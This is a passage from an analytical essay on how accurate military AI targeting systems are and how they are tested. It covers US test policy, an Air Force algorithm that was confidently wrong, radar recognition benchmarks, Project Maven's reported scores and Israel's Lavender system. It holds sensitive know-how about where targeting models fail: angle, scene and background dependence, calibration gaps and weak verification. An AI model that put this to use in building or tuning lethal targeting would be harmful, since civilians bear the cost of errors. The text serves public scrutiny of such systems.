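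The cut has had some effect, but it is too early to tell how much it has affected the quality of evaluations. In August 2025 DOT&E was too short of staff to observe a cybersecurity assessment of the Pentagon's office software, so it planned to review the testers' written report instead. DOT&E also intends to study how recent reductions across the test workforce have affected expertise. It says that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems requires specialists in software integration and data analytics.

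Meanwhile, pressure to field AI quickly has grown. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy built around seven "pace-setting projects", one of which develops AI agents for battle management and decision support. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing and other requirements not set by statute, and set a 30-day deadline for the department to adopt frontier models after their release.

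The waiver power matters because the law requires only part of the system described above. The board cannot waive DOT&E's basic duties, which are statutory, but it can apparently waive the rules on withheld datasets, retraining and drift, which are Pentagon policy. There is no public record of how often the board has waived testing requirements, or whether it has done so for a targeting system.

The 30-day rule concerns frontier models, the general-purpose systems that the AI manual does not cover, so the department has set its shortest deadline for the kind of AI with the least developed test procedures. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of a model's target proposals were wrong, a test team would need to determine whether each of 299 proposals was correct, about ten a day for the month, and find no errors. It would then have to decide how much of the work to repeat for the next release.

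On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum called again for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also named assurance, meaning that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful, as one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum put no office in charge of assurance and directed no funding to it. They add that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects and had said nothing about their status by mid-August.

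In section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress required a team from across the department to develop a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027. Under the 30-day rule, the department could adopt several generations of models before then.

### Learning from users

There is a serious case for giving troops software before testing is complete. Peacetime datasets do not contain the enemy's newest decoys, which analysts at the front may see within days. Their feedback can improve the next version sooner than a formal test planned two years earlier, and can reveal awkward screens, slow connections and confusing labels that engineers would not notice. DOT&E supports part of this argument. It wants to use data from the early operational use of basic versions, build diagnostics into software, and greatly reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor,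 developmental and operational testing. It says faults are much cheaper to fix when found early. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the 2026 deadlines but also think the removal of many older barriers is overdue.

User feedback is a poor measure of accuracy, however, because users see some errors far more often than others. In the earlier example, the detector left 9,811 objects unflagged, including 10 launchers. An analyst who checked 1,000 of those at random would find about one launcher. Few analysts in a war would have time to do that, so their reports would reveal many false flags but almost none of the missed launchers. They would also overlook some false flags. If an analyst accepts a tractor as a launcher and a missile destroys it, the strike may be recorded as a success unless someone later identifies the tractor.

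Combining the test phases saves time and lets operational testers use the contractor's data, but it has a similar drawback. Testers who rely too heavily on that data lose the independence that made their verdict useful. The withheld dataset matters more in a combined test because it may be the only evidence the developer did not help produce.

A safer way to get early feedback is to run the software alongside analysts without letting its flags affect the target list. Testers can compare the two sets of answers and send people to investigate a sample of the disagreements, as well as some objects that neither flagged. This delays the military benefit, which commanders who are short of analysts may find hard to accept. The trial would still be much faster than waiting for a full operational test, and the software's mistakes during it would not put anyone in danger.

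DOT&E plans to overhaul its test policy, guidance and manuals to support faster acquisition, so the 2024 requirements may change. A good way to judge how rigorous AI targeting tests remain will be to check whether testers can still keep a dataset from the developer and delay fielding when the results are bad.

### Britain and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers AI systems from planning to disposal and requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. Project teams have to assess ethical risks and collect evidence that the system is safe and reliable. Compared with the American manual, the directive puts more weight on who is responsible for a system and less on which data the developer may see. Outsiders can learn from it what Britain intends to check, but it contains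 no test results, so they can't use it to judge how accurate any British targeting system is.

China publishes less about its official test procedures, but its military researchers discuss their problems in journals. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of these articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The Chinese experts he read worried about shortages of good military data, weaknesses in sensors and networks, and the difficulty of testing and evaluating AI systems. The articles are imperfect evidence, since researchers may exaggerate a problem to win funding and cannot discuss secret results. But the worry about data is plausible because China has not fought a major war since 1979. Its testers have far fewer records of real strikes to compare with their models' predictions than American or Israeli testers do.

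## The Air Force algorithm that fell from 90 to 25 percent

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a recent test of an experimental target-recognition algorithm. The Air Force first gave the algorithm data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Simpson as saying that after the switch the algorithm was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

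Both figures describe the algorithm's performance on the second set of data, so they don't measure a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. The algorithm estimated that it was right 90% of the time, but the actual rate was 25%. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the original conditions, in which the algorithm reportedly performed well.

His published remarks also leave out the name of the programme, the type of sensor, the number of images and whether the 25% was precision, recall or overall accuracy. If the algorithm got five of 20 images right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%, while 50 out of 200 would narrow the range to 19% to 32%. The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed together, so outsiders can't tell which change reduced accuracy most. Military Times later wrote that the algorithm scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing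 a test, not an operation.

### Confidence and calibration

Simpson said he was less worried about the low accuracy than about the algorithm being "confidently wrong". A detector that is right a quarter of the time can still help analysts if it gives doubtful flags low confidence scores, because they then know which ones to check. If it gives nearly every flag a high score, analysts can't tell which ones to check, and a threshold meant to remove weak detections lets the errors through. Simpson blamed the Air Force for this, not the software, because "we fed it the wrong training data".

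A detector is calibrated when its confidence scores match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the detections it scores at 0.8 should be correct, as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), which covers object detection in changing conditions, explains. Suppose the launcher detector flags 100 objects at the angle it was trained on, and another 100 from a steeper angle, with the same scores both times:

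| Average score | Flags | Correct at the old angle | Correct at the new angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 (90%) | 15 (25%) |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 (60%) | 8 (20%) |

At the old angle, the detector is perfectly calibrated. At the new one, the gap between score and accuracy is 65 percentage points in the first group and 40 in the second. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, averages these gaps in proportion to the size of each group:

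expected calibration error = (0.6 × 65) + (0.4 × 40) = 55 points

An analyst who looked only at the scores would see no difference between the two lists. If Simpson's algorithm had an average score of 90%, its calibration error was at least 65 percentage points.

A well-calibrated detector can still be inaccurate. If a quarter of all images contain a launcher, a program that gives every image a score of 0.25 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate the images with launchers from those without.

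### Why the score can stay high

A model learns any pattern that separates the labelled examples, whether or not the pattern belongs to the target. If every picture of a launcher was taken from the same oblique angle, the pattern may be the length of a shadow or the texture of the ground. From above, the shadow shrinks and different parts of the vehicle become visible.

The confidence score doesn't necessarily fall when this happens. A typical classifier calculates a raw score for each type of object it was trained to recognize, then converts these scores into percentages that add up to 100. It has no percentage for "none of these" unless the developers add one. If an image unlike anything in the training data produces a much higher raw score for "launcher" than for any other type, the classifier still reports high confidence. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced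 SAR Ship Classification* (2026) notes that scores of this kind tend to be overconfident.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls AI "brittle" when it can't adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. She told Defense One that a model becomes brittle when too much of its training data comes from one vantage point. Maven's loss of accuracy between regions is a similar problem.

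### Standard and extended conditions

Researchers have studied this failure most closely in synthetic aperture radar, which builds detailed images from the echoes a moving aircraft or satellite collects. It works day or night and through cloud. Simpson did not say whether his sensors were radars, so these experiments show how such a failure can happen but don't establish what happened in his test.

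The classic benchmark is MSTAR, a public set of US radar images of ten military vehicles, collected in the 1990s. In its standard operating conditions, models train on images taken at a depression angle of 17° (how far below the horizon the radar looks) and are tested on images taken at 15°. Modern networks score about 99%. In extended operating conditions, the test images differ more from the training images, for example in the angle or the version of the vehicle. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of the field, gives an average accuracy across methods of 98% at 30° but 76% at 45°.

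Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, introduced a harder benchmark from China's National University of Defense Technology, with drone radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. One of the strongest general-purpose networks they tested, ConvNeXt, produced these results, where guessing would score 2.5%:

| Difference between training and test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random split of the same images) | 96.0% |
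| Radar frequency band | 88.4% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 83.1% |
| Depression angle: trained at 15°, tested at 30° | 63.2% |
| Depression angle: trained at 15°, tested at 45° | 45.1% |
| Depression angle: trained at 15°, tested at 60° | 21.3% |
| Scene: trained in open ground, tested among buildings and trees | 16.5% |

Changing the radar's settings reduced accuracy much less than changing the angle or the scene. But the extended tests also used fewer training images than the standard one, which probably explains part of the drop.

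*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) removed that complication by giving every model the same number of training images. A model trained at 15° scored 88% on new images from that angle and 22% at 60°. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, because it left fewer from the angle closest to the test. So a developer who follows Cummings's diagnosis and collects more varied images also needs more images in total, including some taken close to the angle of use.

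Shaya also simulated a common gap in military image libraries, in which most vehicles have images from the angle of use but a few do not. With a 45° gap, accuracy on those few vehicles was only 9%, compared with 22% when no vehicle had images from that angle. The model mislabeled about 90% of their images as vehicles that did have images from that angle. Its accuracy on the better-covered vehicles was 69%, so a user checking familiar types might not suspect a problem.

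### Recognising the field instead of the vehicle

To test how much models rely on the background, Shaya blacked out the centre of each MSTAR image, including the whole vehicle, and left only a thin frame of ground around the edge. Models trained and tested on these frames still named the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On the Chinese benchmark, models that saw no vehicle scored 63%.

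Researchers had reported this weakness in MSTAR by 2004. Most of its public images come from the same location, so the ground around each vehicle looks similar in the training and test sets. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) points out that this similarity normally hides how heavily a model depends on the background. A developer could hold back test images as the rules require and still report 99% accuracy without knowing how much of that score came from the vehicles.

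Relying on the background lowers accuracy when the scene changes. Shaya's models scored 97% in the scenes they were trained on and 23% in new ones. Accuracy in the new scenes rose to 31% when everything but the vehicle was blacked out, so the misleading background accounts for about eight points of the 74-point loss. Much of the rest may come from changes in how the vehicles appear, since buildings and trees partly hide them and add their own echoes.

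SARATR-X, a larger model trained on about 180,000 radar images, did not solve the problem. After Shaya adapted it to these tests, its accuracy in new scenes was only 17%. It also scored four to six points higher than ConvNeXt when the vehicle was missing, so it relied more on the background.

### Synthetic training images

Armies can rarely photograph enemy missiles from every angle, so developers increasingly create synthetic training images. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga et al., 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, explains that the difference between synthetic and real images is itself a form of distribution shift. The review also recommends testing models with synthetic images, because testers can change one condition at a time and see where a model fails.

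In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) at US Navy and Air Force laboratories measured this shift with 50 models that differed only in their random starting values. They trained the models on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types. Models trained on the plain simulations identified only 11% to 26% of real images correctly. Adding heavy random noise to the training images raised this to between 73% and 92%. But the researchers chose the amount of noise by checking results on those same real images, and a force facing an unfamiliar missile might not have real images to check against.

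The noise helped less when the angle changed. The 50 models averaged 79% on real images from about the same angles as their training data, but 54% on real images from a steeper angle, 30°. Individual models ranged from 10.5% to 95.6% at 30°, although that test had only 114 images of two vehicle types. Because the results varied so much, a good result from one training run is weak evidence that the next will do well.

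French defence-funded work has come closer to the score of models trained on real images. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) used 3D vehicle models from the internet and two radar simulators with different physical assumptions. Training on images from one simulator gave 80.6% accuracy on real MSTAR images, training on the other gave 86.4%, and training on both gave 87.9%. A fifth of the T-72 tank images were misclassified as T-62s, a similar tank, and counting the two as one class raises accuracy to 92.1%. The team reports similar results with a different radar and different targets, in a test where the people training the models had never seen the test data.

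Simulation can also miss small details that affect accuracy. In a follow-up, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) found that simulating the wrong kind of rough ground lowered accuracy by up to four points, and simulating perfectly flat ground lowered it by seven. Varying the ground during training brought accuracy to 87%. The simulated angles were within three degrees of the real ones, so these experiments measure the accuracy lost by replacing real images, not by moving the sensor. But the simulator can produce 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card, which makes it practical to cover many more angles.

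Image generators are another option when real photographs are scarce. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues had only eight photographs of each of 15 military vehicles for *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026). Adding generated pictures raised their detector's score, which combines precision and recall, by up to eight points.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

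Another approach is to leave the model as it is and warn users when an image looks unlike its training data. Rainey and colleagues tried this by measuring how far each image lay from its nearest training example in the model's internal representation. The method flagged all the images of household objects and random noise they used as a check, and 82% to 96% of the radar images from 30°. It would probably have given some warning in a case like Simpson's.

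However, the method was a poor guide to whether the model was right. One model classified 94% of the clean simulated images correctly, but the method flagged 91% of them as unfamiliar. Among real images from the usual angles, discarding the flagged ones removed 16% to 32% of the images and raised accuracy by two to seven percentage points across the four models the researchers examined closely. An analyst who trusted the model on every unflagged image would still have accepted many errors.

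### Correcting the confidence scores

Recalibration adjusts confidence scores to match observed accuracy, but it generally does not change the model's answers. A perfect recalibration of Simpson's algorithm would have lowered its average confidence from 90% to 25%. It would still have been wrong three times out of four, but its users would have known that. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar result with street scenes in fog, where recalibration improved the scores but the detector still located objects less accurately.

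The adjustment also has to use data from the new conditions. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) finds that existing recalibration methods overestimate a model's accuracy in new conditions when developers have adapted it without labelled examples from those conditions, because the methods rely on data from the old ones. If the true accuracy is about 25%, testers need roughly 290 independent labelled images to measure it to within five points. Even that many could be hard to collect for a missile seen from a new angle in wartime.

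Shaya suggests a simpler safeguard for changes of angle. The operators know where the sensor was, so software can compare its angle with those in the training library and send the image to an analyst if the difference is too large. In Simpson's test, this rule could have stopped the near-vertical images before the algorithm scored them. It would not catch a new decoy or an unfamiliar background, because it checks only the sensor's angle.

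## Maven's accuracy in exercises and in the field

The Pentagon launched Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, which it was collecting faster than analysts could watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the main book on Maven, reports that the programme's budget is classified and that journalists have been unable for years to obtain its records under freedom of information law. Nearly all the public accuracy figures come from that book, by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, and from her earlier reporting.

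| Place and period | Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, from late 2017 | Wrong more than half the time | Detections in drone video |
| Afghanistan, 2018 or later | 70% | "Success", undefined |
| Philippines, date unknown | 30% or lower | "Success" or "accuracy", undefined |
| Ukraine, early 2022 | 10–30% before retraining | "Detection scores", undefined |
| Tests with the 18th Airborne Corps, published 2024 | About 60%, against 84% for analysts | Objects correctly identified |

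None of these figures comes with a public test report or a number of images.

### First use in Somalia

Maven's team installed its first algorithms at Baladogle, a base in Somalia, before the end of 2017. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson says the team picked Somalia partly because a failure there would upset few people. The software examined each frame of video separately, so the box around a person flickered as the model detected him in one frame and missed him in the next. It also flagged far too much; *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, mentions clouds labelled as flying school buses.

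The special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. Someone who understood drone video then came to work beside them and persuaded them to try again. During one live raid, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But Kraus reports that more than half of its detections were wrong.

This is the clearest published figure because it is a share of detections, which puts precision below 50%. It doesn't measure how many people and vehicles the software missed. Kraus doesn't say who counted the errors or how. If the software mistakes a rock for a person for ten seconds in video at 30 frames a second, that could count as one wrong detection or as 300.

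### Afghanistan and the Philippines

In 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. In Afghanistan the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, but it improved. *Point, click, destroy* gives a success rate of 70% for Afghanistan and 30% for the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy in the Philippines fell to 30% "or lower", and that the objects were different as well as the background. Several conditions changed together, as in the Air Force test that Simpson described, so the drop can't show how much each one mattered.

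The missing definition of success also matters because the 30% could be precision or recall. If it was precision, seven in ten of the software's flags were wrong, and analysts in the Philippines had the tedious job of discarding them. If it was recall, the software missed seven in ten targets, and the analysts could not tell which ones.

Poor labels were part of the problem. The team first asked volunteers from the armed services to label the training images, but their work was inconsistent, and some became so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. Commercial firms took over, with mixed results. Faulty labels can distort test scores as well as training. The team also had no measurement of how well people did the same task, so it struggled to tell how an algorithm compared with an analyst.

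### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. Its Scarlet Dragon series started as a tabletop exercise, according to the Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. In the first live version, late that year, an algorithm helped troops find an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images. The tank stood in the open on the Corps's base in North Carolina. The system passed the data to a Marine missile unit, which struck the target.

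Brigadier General John Cogbill, the Corps's deputy commander, told a conference in 2024 that this "digital target pass" had taken 743 minutes and that, after at least ten rounds of exercises, the Corps could do it in under a minute. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reported both figures, but not whether the later passes involved the same steps or a comparable target.

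A faster pass is a real military gain because a launcher has less time to drive away. But the time does not measure accuracy, since it would be the same if the object were a tractor. The first target, an inflatable tank, was also an easy one. The exercise counted detecting it as a success, though in a war it would be a decoy that the enemy wanted detected.

The results mostly concern speed because the Corps's commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. Probasco (2024) describes this approach in *Building the Tech Coalition*, based on interviews with participants and her observation of one event. She reports that about 20 people using Maven Smart System matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hope units will eventually make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Probasco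 studied how the Corps built the system, deliberately left out operational details, and gives no error rate for either cell.

Besides data transfer, the exercises covered the whole sequence from finding a possible target and checking that it was lawful to firing at it. Soldiers practised this first in simulations and then with live rounds. Testers and evaluators took part. The developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises, so they soon learned what had failed.

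In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed. They told the developers, who improved it for a wider range of conditions. ECS Federal, the contractor that managed the suppliers, also used feedback from soldiers and programme staff to find better developers, and it dropped some companies. The Corps has released no scores from before and after these changes, so it is unknown how much user feedback improved the models.

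The format is also loose for a test. Chief Warrant Officer Sean Benson, who works on imagery for the Corps, said of the December 2025 round, "It's not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables." That freedom suits people trying out new ideas, but to support an accuracy claim, testers would have to set the targets, the number of trials and the pass mark before they saw any results.

### Retraining for Ukraine

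After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Corps sent staff to Europe and used Maven to look for Russian equipment. At first, the models couldn't recognise tanks or pick out objects in snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they couldn't be used for battle damage assessment. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores had fallen to between 10% and 30%.

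The Americans collected more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and asked Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers for better algorithms. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the team had algorithms retrained overnight. She told The Wire China that the scores recovered, but "that took time". By May, according to Kraus, the Corps was frequently sending Ukraine "points of interest", a name that avoided the word "targets". On its busiest day it sent 267.

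Neither account gives the improved scores. The column provided convenient training images, but its tanks were all on one road in much the same weather. A model trained on these images might do well on other pictures of the column and still miss tanks in other settings, such as one parked beside a barn.

In 2021–22 the team cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*. The criteria aren't public, and many of the discarded algorithms may have been for other sensors or objects. If the team chose the two dozen by their test scores, those scores were probably higher than the algorithms' true accuracy. For example, if all 1,500 had a true accuracy of 60% and testers tried each on 100 images, the best 24 would average about 72% through luck alone. The team could have corrected for this by testing the two dozen again on new images.

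*Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still making ten false detections per square kilometre long after the Americans began using it in Ukraine. Testers often count errors by area in this kind of search because a landscape has no set number of non-targets to divide by. At that rate, a square ten kilometres on each side would produce 1,000 false detections. If it also held 50 real vehicles and the model found them all, fewer than 5% of the detections would be correct. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each detection would need almost three hours to check them all.

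*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) reports that Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who ran Maven until late 2021, pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in wars. He argued that fielding AI before it was ready was the only way to improve it and to teach troops how to use it. Experience in Ukraine partly supports his argument, since the models improved once they had pictures of the war. But militaries can collect some images before a conflict, as the United States began doing on a large scale with Chinese vessels in 2023. It later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson says the model's accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be", and spray on a drone boat's only camera can interrupt the tracking.

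### One source for the 30 percent figure

Articles about Maven now cite a figure of about 30% for jungle, snow and damaged tanks. The Philippine figure and the top of the Ukrainian range are separate results from different places, but both reached the public through Manson, who wrote about Maven for Bloomberg in 2024 and gave more detail in her 2026 book and interviews about it. Articles that repeat the 30% figure are therefore not independent measurements. The figure is best read as an insider's rough estimate of how badly the models did in unfamiliar surroundings before retraining, not as Maven's accuracy today.

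### Sixty percent against 84

The comparison with human analysts also comes from Bloomberg's reporting in 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter's summary of it, says that in tests Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, while analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. It adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate dropped elsewhere. The summary doesn't state when the tests took place, who scored them, how many objects or what types were used, how long the analysts had, or how often each side flagged something that wasn't there.

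Maven's defenders reply that its detections are leads for analysts to check. An algorithm can search far more territory than any human could. Whether this is an adequate response to the low score depends on how the analysts divide their time.

Suppose an area contains 100 enemy vehicles, and treat both percentages as recall. There are three ways to search it:

- If analysts have time to study every image, they find 84 vehicles without Maven. If they also look at Maven's flags, and its misses are unrelated to theirs, the total rises to about 94.
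- If they look only at what Maven flags, they never see 40 of the vehicles. If they recognise 84% of the other 60, they find about 50.
- If they have time for only a tenth of the images and no software to help, they find about eight.

A detector that is worse than an analyst can still be very useful to a force with more imagery than its analysts can review, provided that checking false flags doesn't use up the time it saves. The same detector does harm if a commander uses it to replace a full search that the staff could have done. Its usefulness also depends on people checking the leads. One officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

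Maven's defenders have some striking cases. In one, an analyst noticed a shepherd just before a drone strike, 40 seconds after he had walked into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. A warning that early could save a life. But the team ran this test on a video in which people had been slow, and the published account doesn't include how many false alarms the software would have raised on an ordinary day. A member of the Maven team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but it was worse on the Corps's test.

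### Accreditation and a classified evaluation

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which now manages the development of Maven's image-analysis models, started its own pilot scheme for accrediting computer vision models in 2024. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reports that the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said good models were essential because positive identification decides whether the country is right or has to apologise.

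Accreditation examines how a programme develops and tests its models, as NGA (2024) explained at the launch. This is useful because many of the gaps in Maven's published figures concern method. However, a developer could follow a sound procedure, find that a model is right 60% of the time and report this honestly. NGA has not published a minimum accuracy score for accreditation.

By May 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had accredited two models, one of which Maven used. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, announced them without giving scores for either. He also mentioned a "model card", a standard document that normally sets out what a model is for, what data it learned from and how it performed, but he didn't describe the criteria the agency had written for it. Maven took about two dozen models to Ukraine, so one accredited model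 is a small part of the programme.

In 2026 the agency opened an accreditation campaign to industry, with a closing date of 21 July. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) quotes its deputy director, Brett Markham, as saying that the agency "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build frontier models from scratch. Its need to check suppliers' claims grows as it depends on them more. There is no public count of the models that passed.

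The Department of War OIG has also evaluated the programme, but its report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, is classified. A public database lists the report with one recommendation, which is also classified and is still open. The title refers to integration, so the inspectors may have studied how the agency absorbed the programme without measuring the accuracy of its models.

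The evaluation is dated 10 February 2026. On 29 June, the Department of War's inspector general announced a follow-up in *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). It covers open recommendations from five earlier reports, including the February evaluation. Its stated objective is to determine the status of those recommendations, which doesn't require testing a model.

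### Official figures since 2025

Recent official statements describe Maven's size and speed. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said it had 20,000 active users and produced millions of detections a day. Even with one million detections a day and 99% accuracy, 10,000 would be wrong every day. He said nothing in targeting was more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. He then said the best measure of the year's progress was how quickly the models reached a conclusion, and reported that their time lag had improved by 80%.

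Markham (2026), in *National Security Space Programs*, told Congress in March 2026 that Maven had more than 30,000 active users and that military commands reported it had cut the time needed to detect objects of interest by as much as 80% "in some cases". This figure measures how long users take to find something, whereas Whitworth's measures how long a model takes to process an image. Markham gave no figure for precision, recall or overall accuracy. The models may well be much better than they were in 2022, but the cut in search time doesn't show this, because a detector that makes as many mistakes as before could also produce it.

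## Lavender and the 90 percent figure in Gaza

The figures reported for Maven concern things that appear in an image, such as a tank or a person in the bushes. Israeli intelligence officers say the military used software in Gaza to assess whether a person belongs to an armed group, which an image alone cannot show. The best-known accuracy figure for that software, 90%, comes from an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham.

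*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published by +972 Magazine, drew on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They said the Lavender software marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The magazine reported that, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and judged about 90% to be correctly linked to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists automatically.

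The sample, the checkers' instructions and the exact result are not public. Fortune (2024) cautioned that the officers were unnamed and their accounts unverified. Six accounts of the same practice are better evidence than one, but it isn't known how many of the officers saw the check's results.

### A score for every resident

Lavender gives each resident of Gaza a score for suspected membership of an armed group, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper on the system in June 2026. In an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they said that the scores run from 1 to 100. Rehak listed phone locations, communications records, payments and family ties among the inputs. Officers set a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

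Much of the technical evidence comes from a presentation in February 2023 by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021, which Human Rights Watch believes was Lavender or a closely related system. It used positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give the model a small group of people the military already regards as militants and a much larger unlabelled group. The model learns what sets the small group apart, then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble it.

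The unlabelled group contains civilians and undiscovered militants, and the developers don't know which are which. They can't calculate precision from the training data because it has no confirmed civilians, so someone has to investigate a sample of names. A score of 90 also doesn't mean a 90% chance of membership. To convert scores into probabilities, developers usually assume that the known militants are a random sample of all militants. That is doubtful here, because intelligence services find some members, such as commanders or people careless with their phones, more easily than others.

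The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this description. It told the Guardian in April 2024 that it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It added that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The denial of any predictive system is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, unless the officer was describing a different tool or one the military no longer used.

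A separate system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), suggests buildings and other structures as targets. In an account last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says it first used the Gospel in an operation in 2021 to direct analysts towards objects that might have a military connection. Human Rights Watch, citing media reports, says the Gospel's outputs include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", which are civilian structures attacked to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas.

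The 90% figure applies only to Lavender, and there is no comparable public figure for the Gospel. Testing the Gospel would require different ground truth, a record of what each building was used for at the time. Labeling a house as a militant's home would also depend on someone having identified the militant correctly.

### What counted as a correct name

The checkers drew their sample from people Lavender had marked, so the 90 percent figure measures precision. Recall is unknown, because finding the militants Lavender missed would have required investigating people below the threshold too.

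The result also depends on what "linked to Hamas" meant. Hamas governed Gaza, so its employees included police officers and clerks. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Abraham later said in a +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, that the people the army targeted as junior militants could include members of Hamas's civilian apparatus.

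If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a rescue worker as a correct identification. Suppose they examined 300 names and confirmed 270, but 30 of those 270 worked only for the civil administration. Lavender would then be 90% accurate at finding people connected with Hamas, but 80% accurate at finding members of its armed wing.

Human Rights Watch also worries about who sets the labels. It notes that Israeli authorities define terrorist groups broadly and have banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank on that basis. It does not show that such definitions entered Lavender's training data. But according to the sources, the military's own staff supplied the intelligence, decided who the known militants were and checked the results, so the same mistaken belief could affect all three steps.

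A good check needs evidence that the software did not use. If a militant gives his old phone to a cousin, the phone's history may lead the model to mark the cousin as a militant. A checker who opens the same history will see the same contacts and may well confirm the mistake. A captured payroll or a well-placed informant would provide better evidence. It is not clear from the published accounts which kind of evidence the checkers used. They could also have wrongly rejected real militants about whom the army knew little, which would make Lavender look less accurate than it was.

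The IDF's published rules do not fully settle whether analysts must check a suggestion against evidence the system did not use. For the Gospel, the rules require an analyst to examine a suggestion independently, in light of the sources behind it, and to consider additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst could apparently follow that rule and still confirm a suggestion using only the evidence that produced it. For Lavender, the IDF says only that staff regularly update the database and verify its data, and that a person's inclusion is not enough to make him a target.

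### From several hundred names to 37,000

If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. The uncertainty depends on the size of the sample, which the sources gave only as several hundred. For an illustrative sample of 300 with 30 errors, the usual approximation is:

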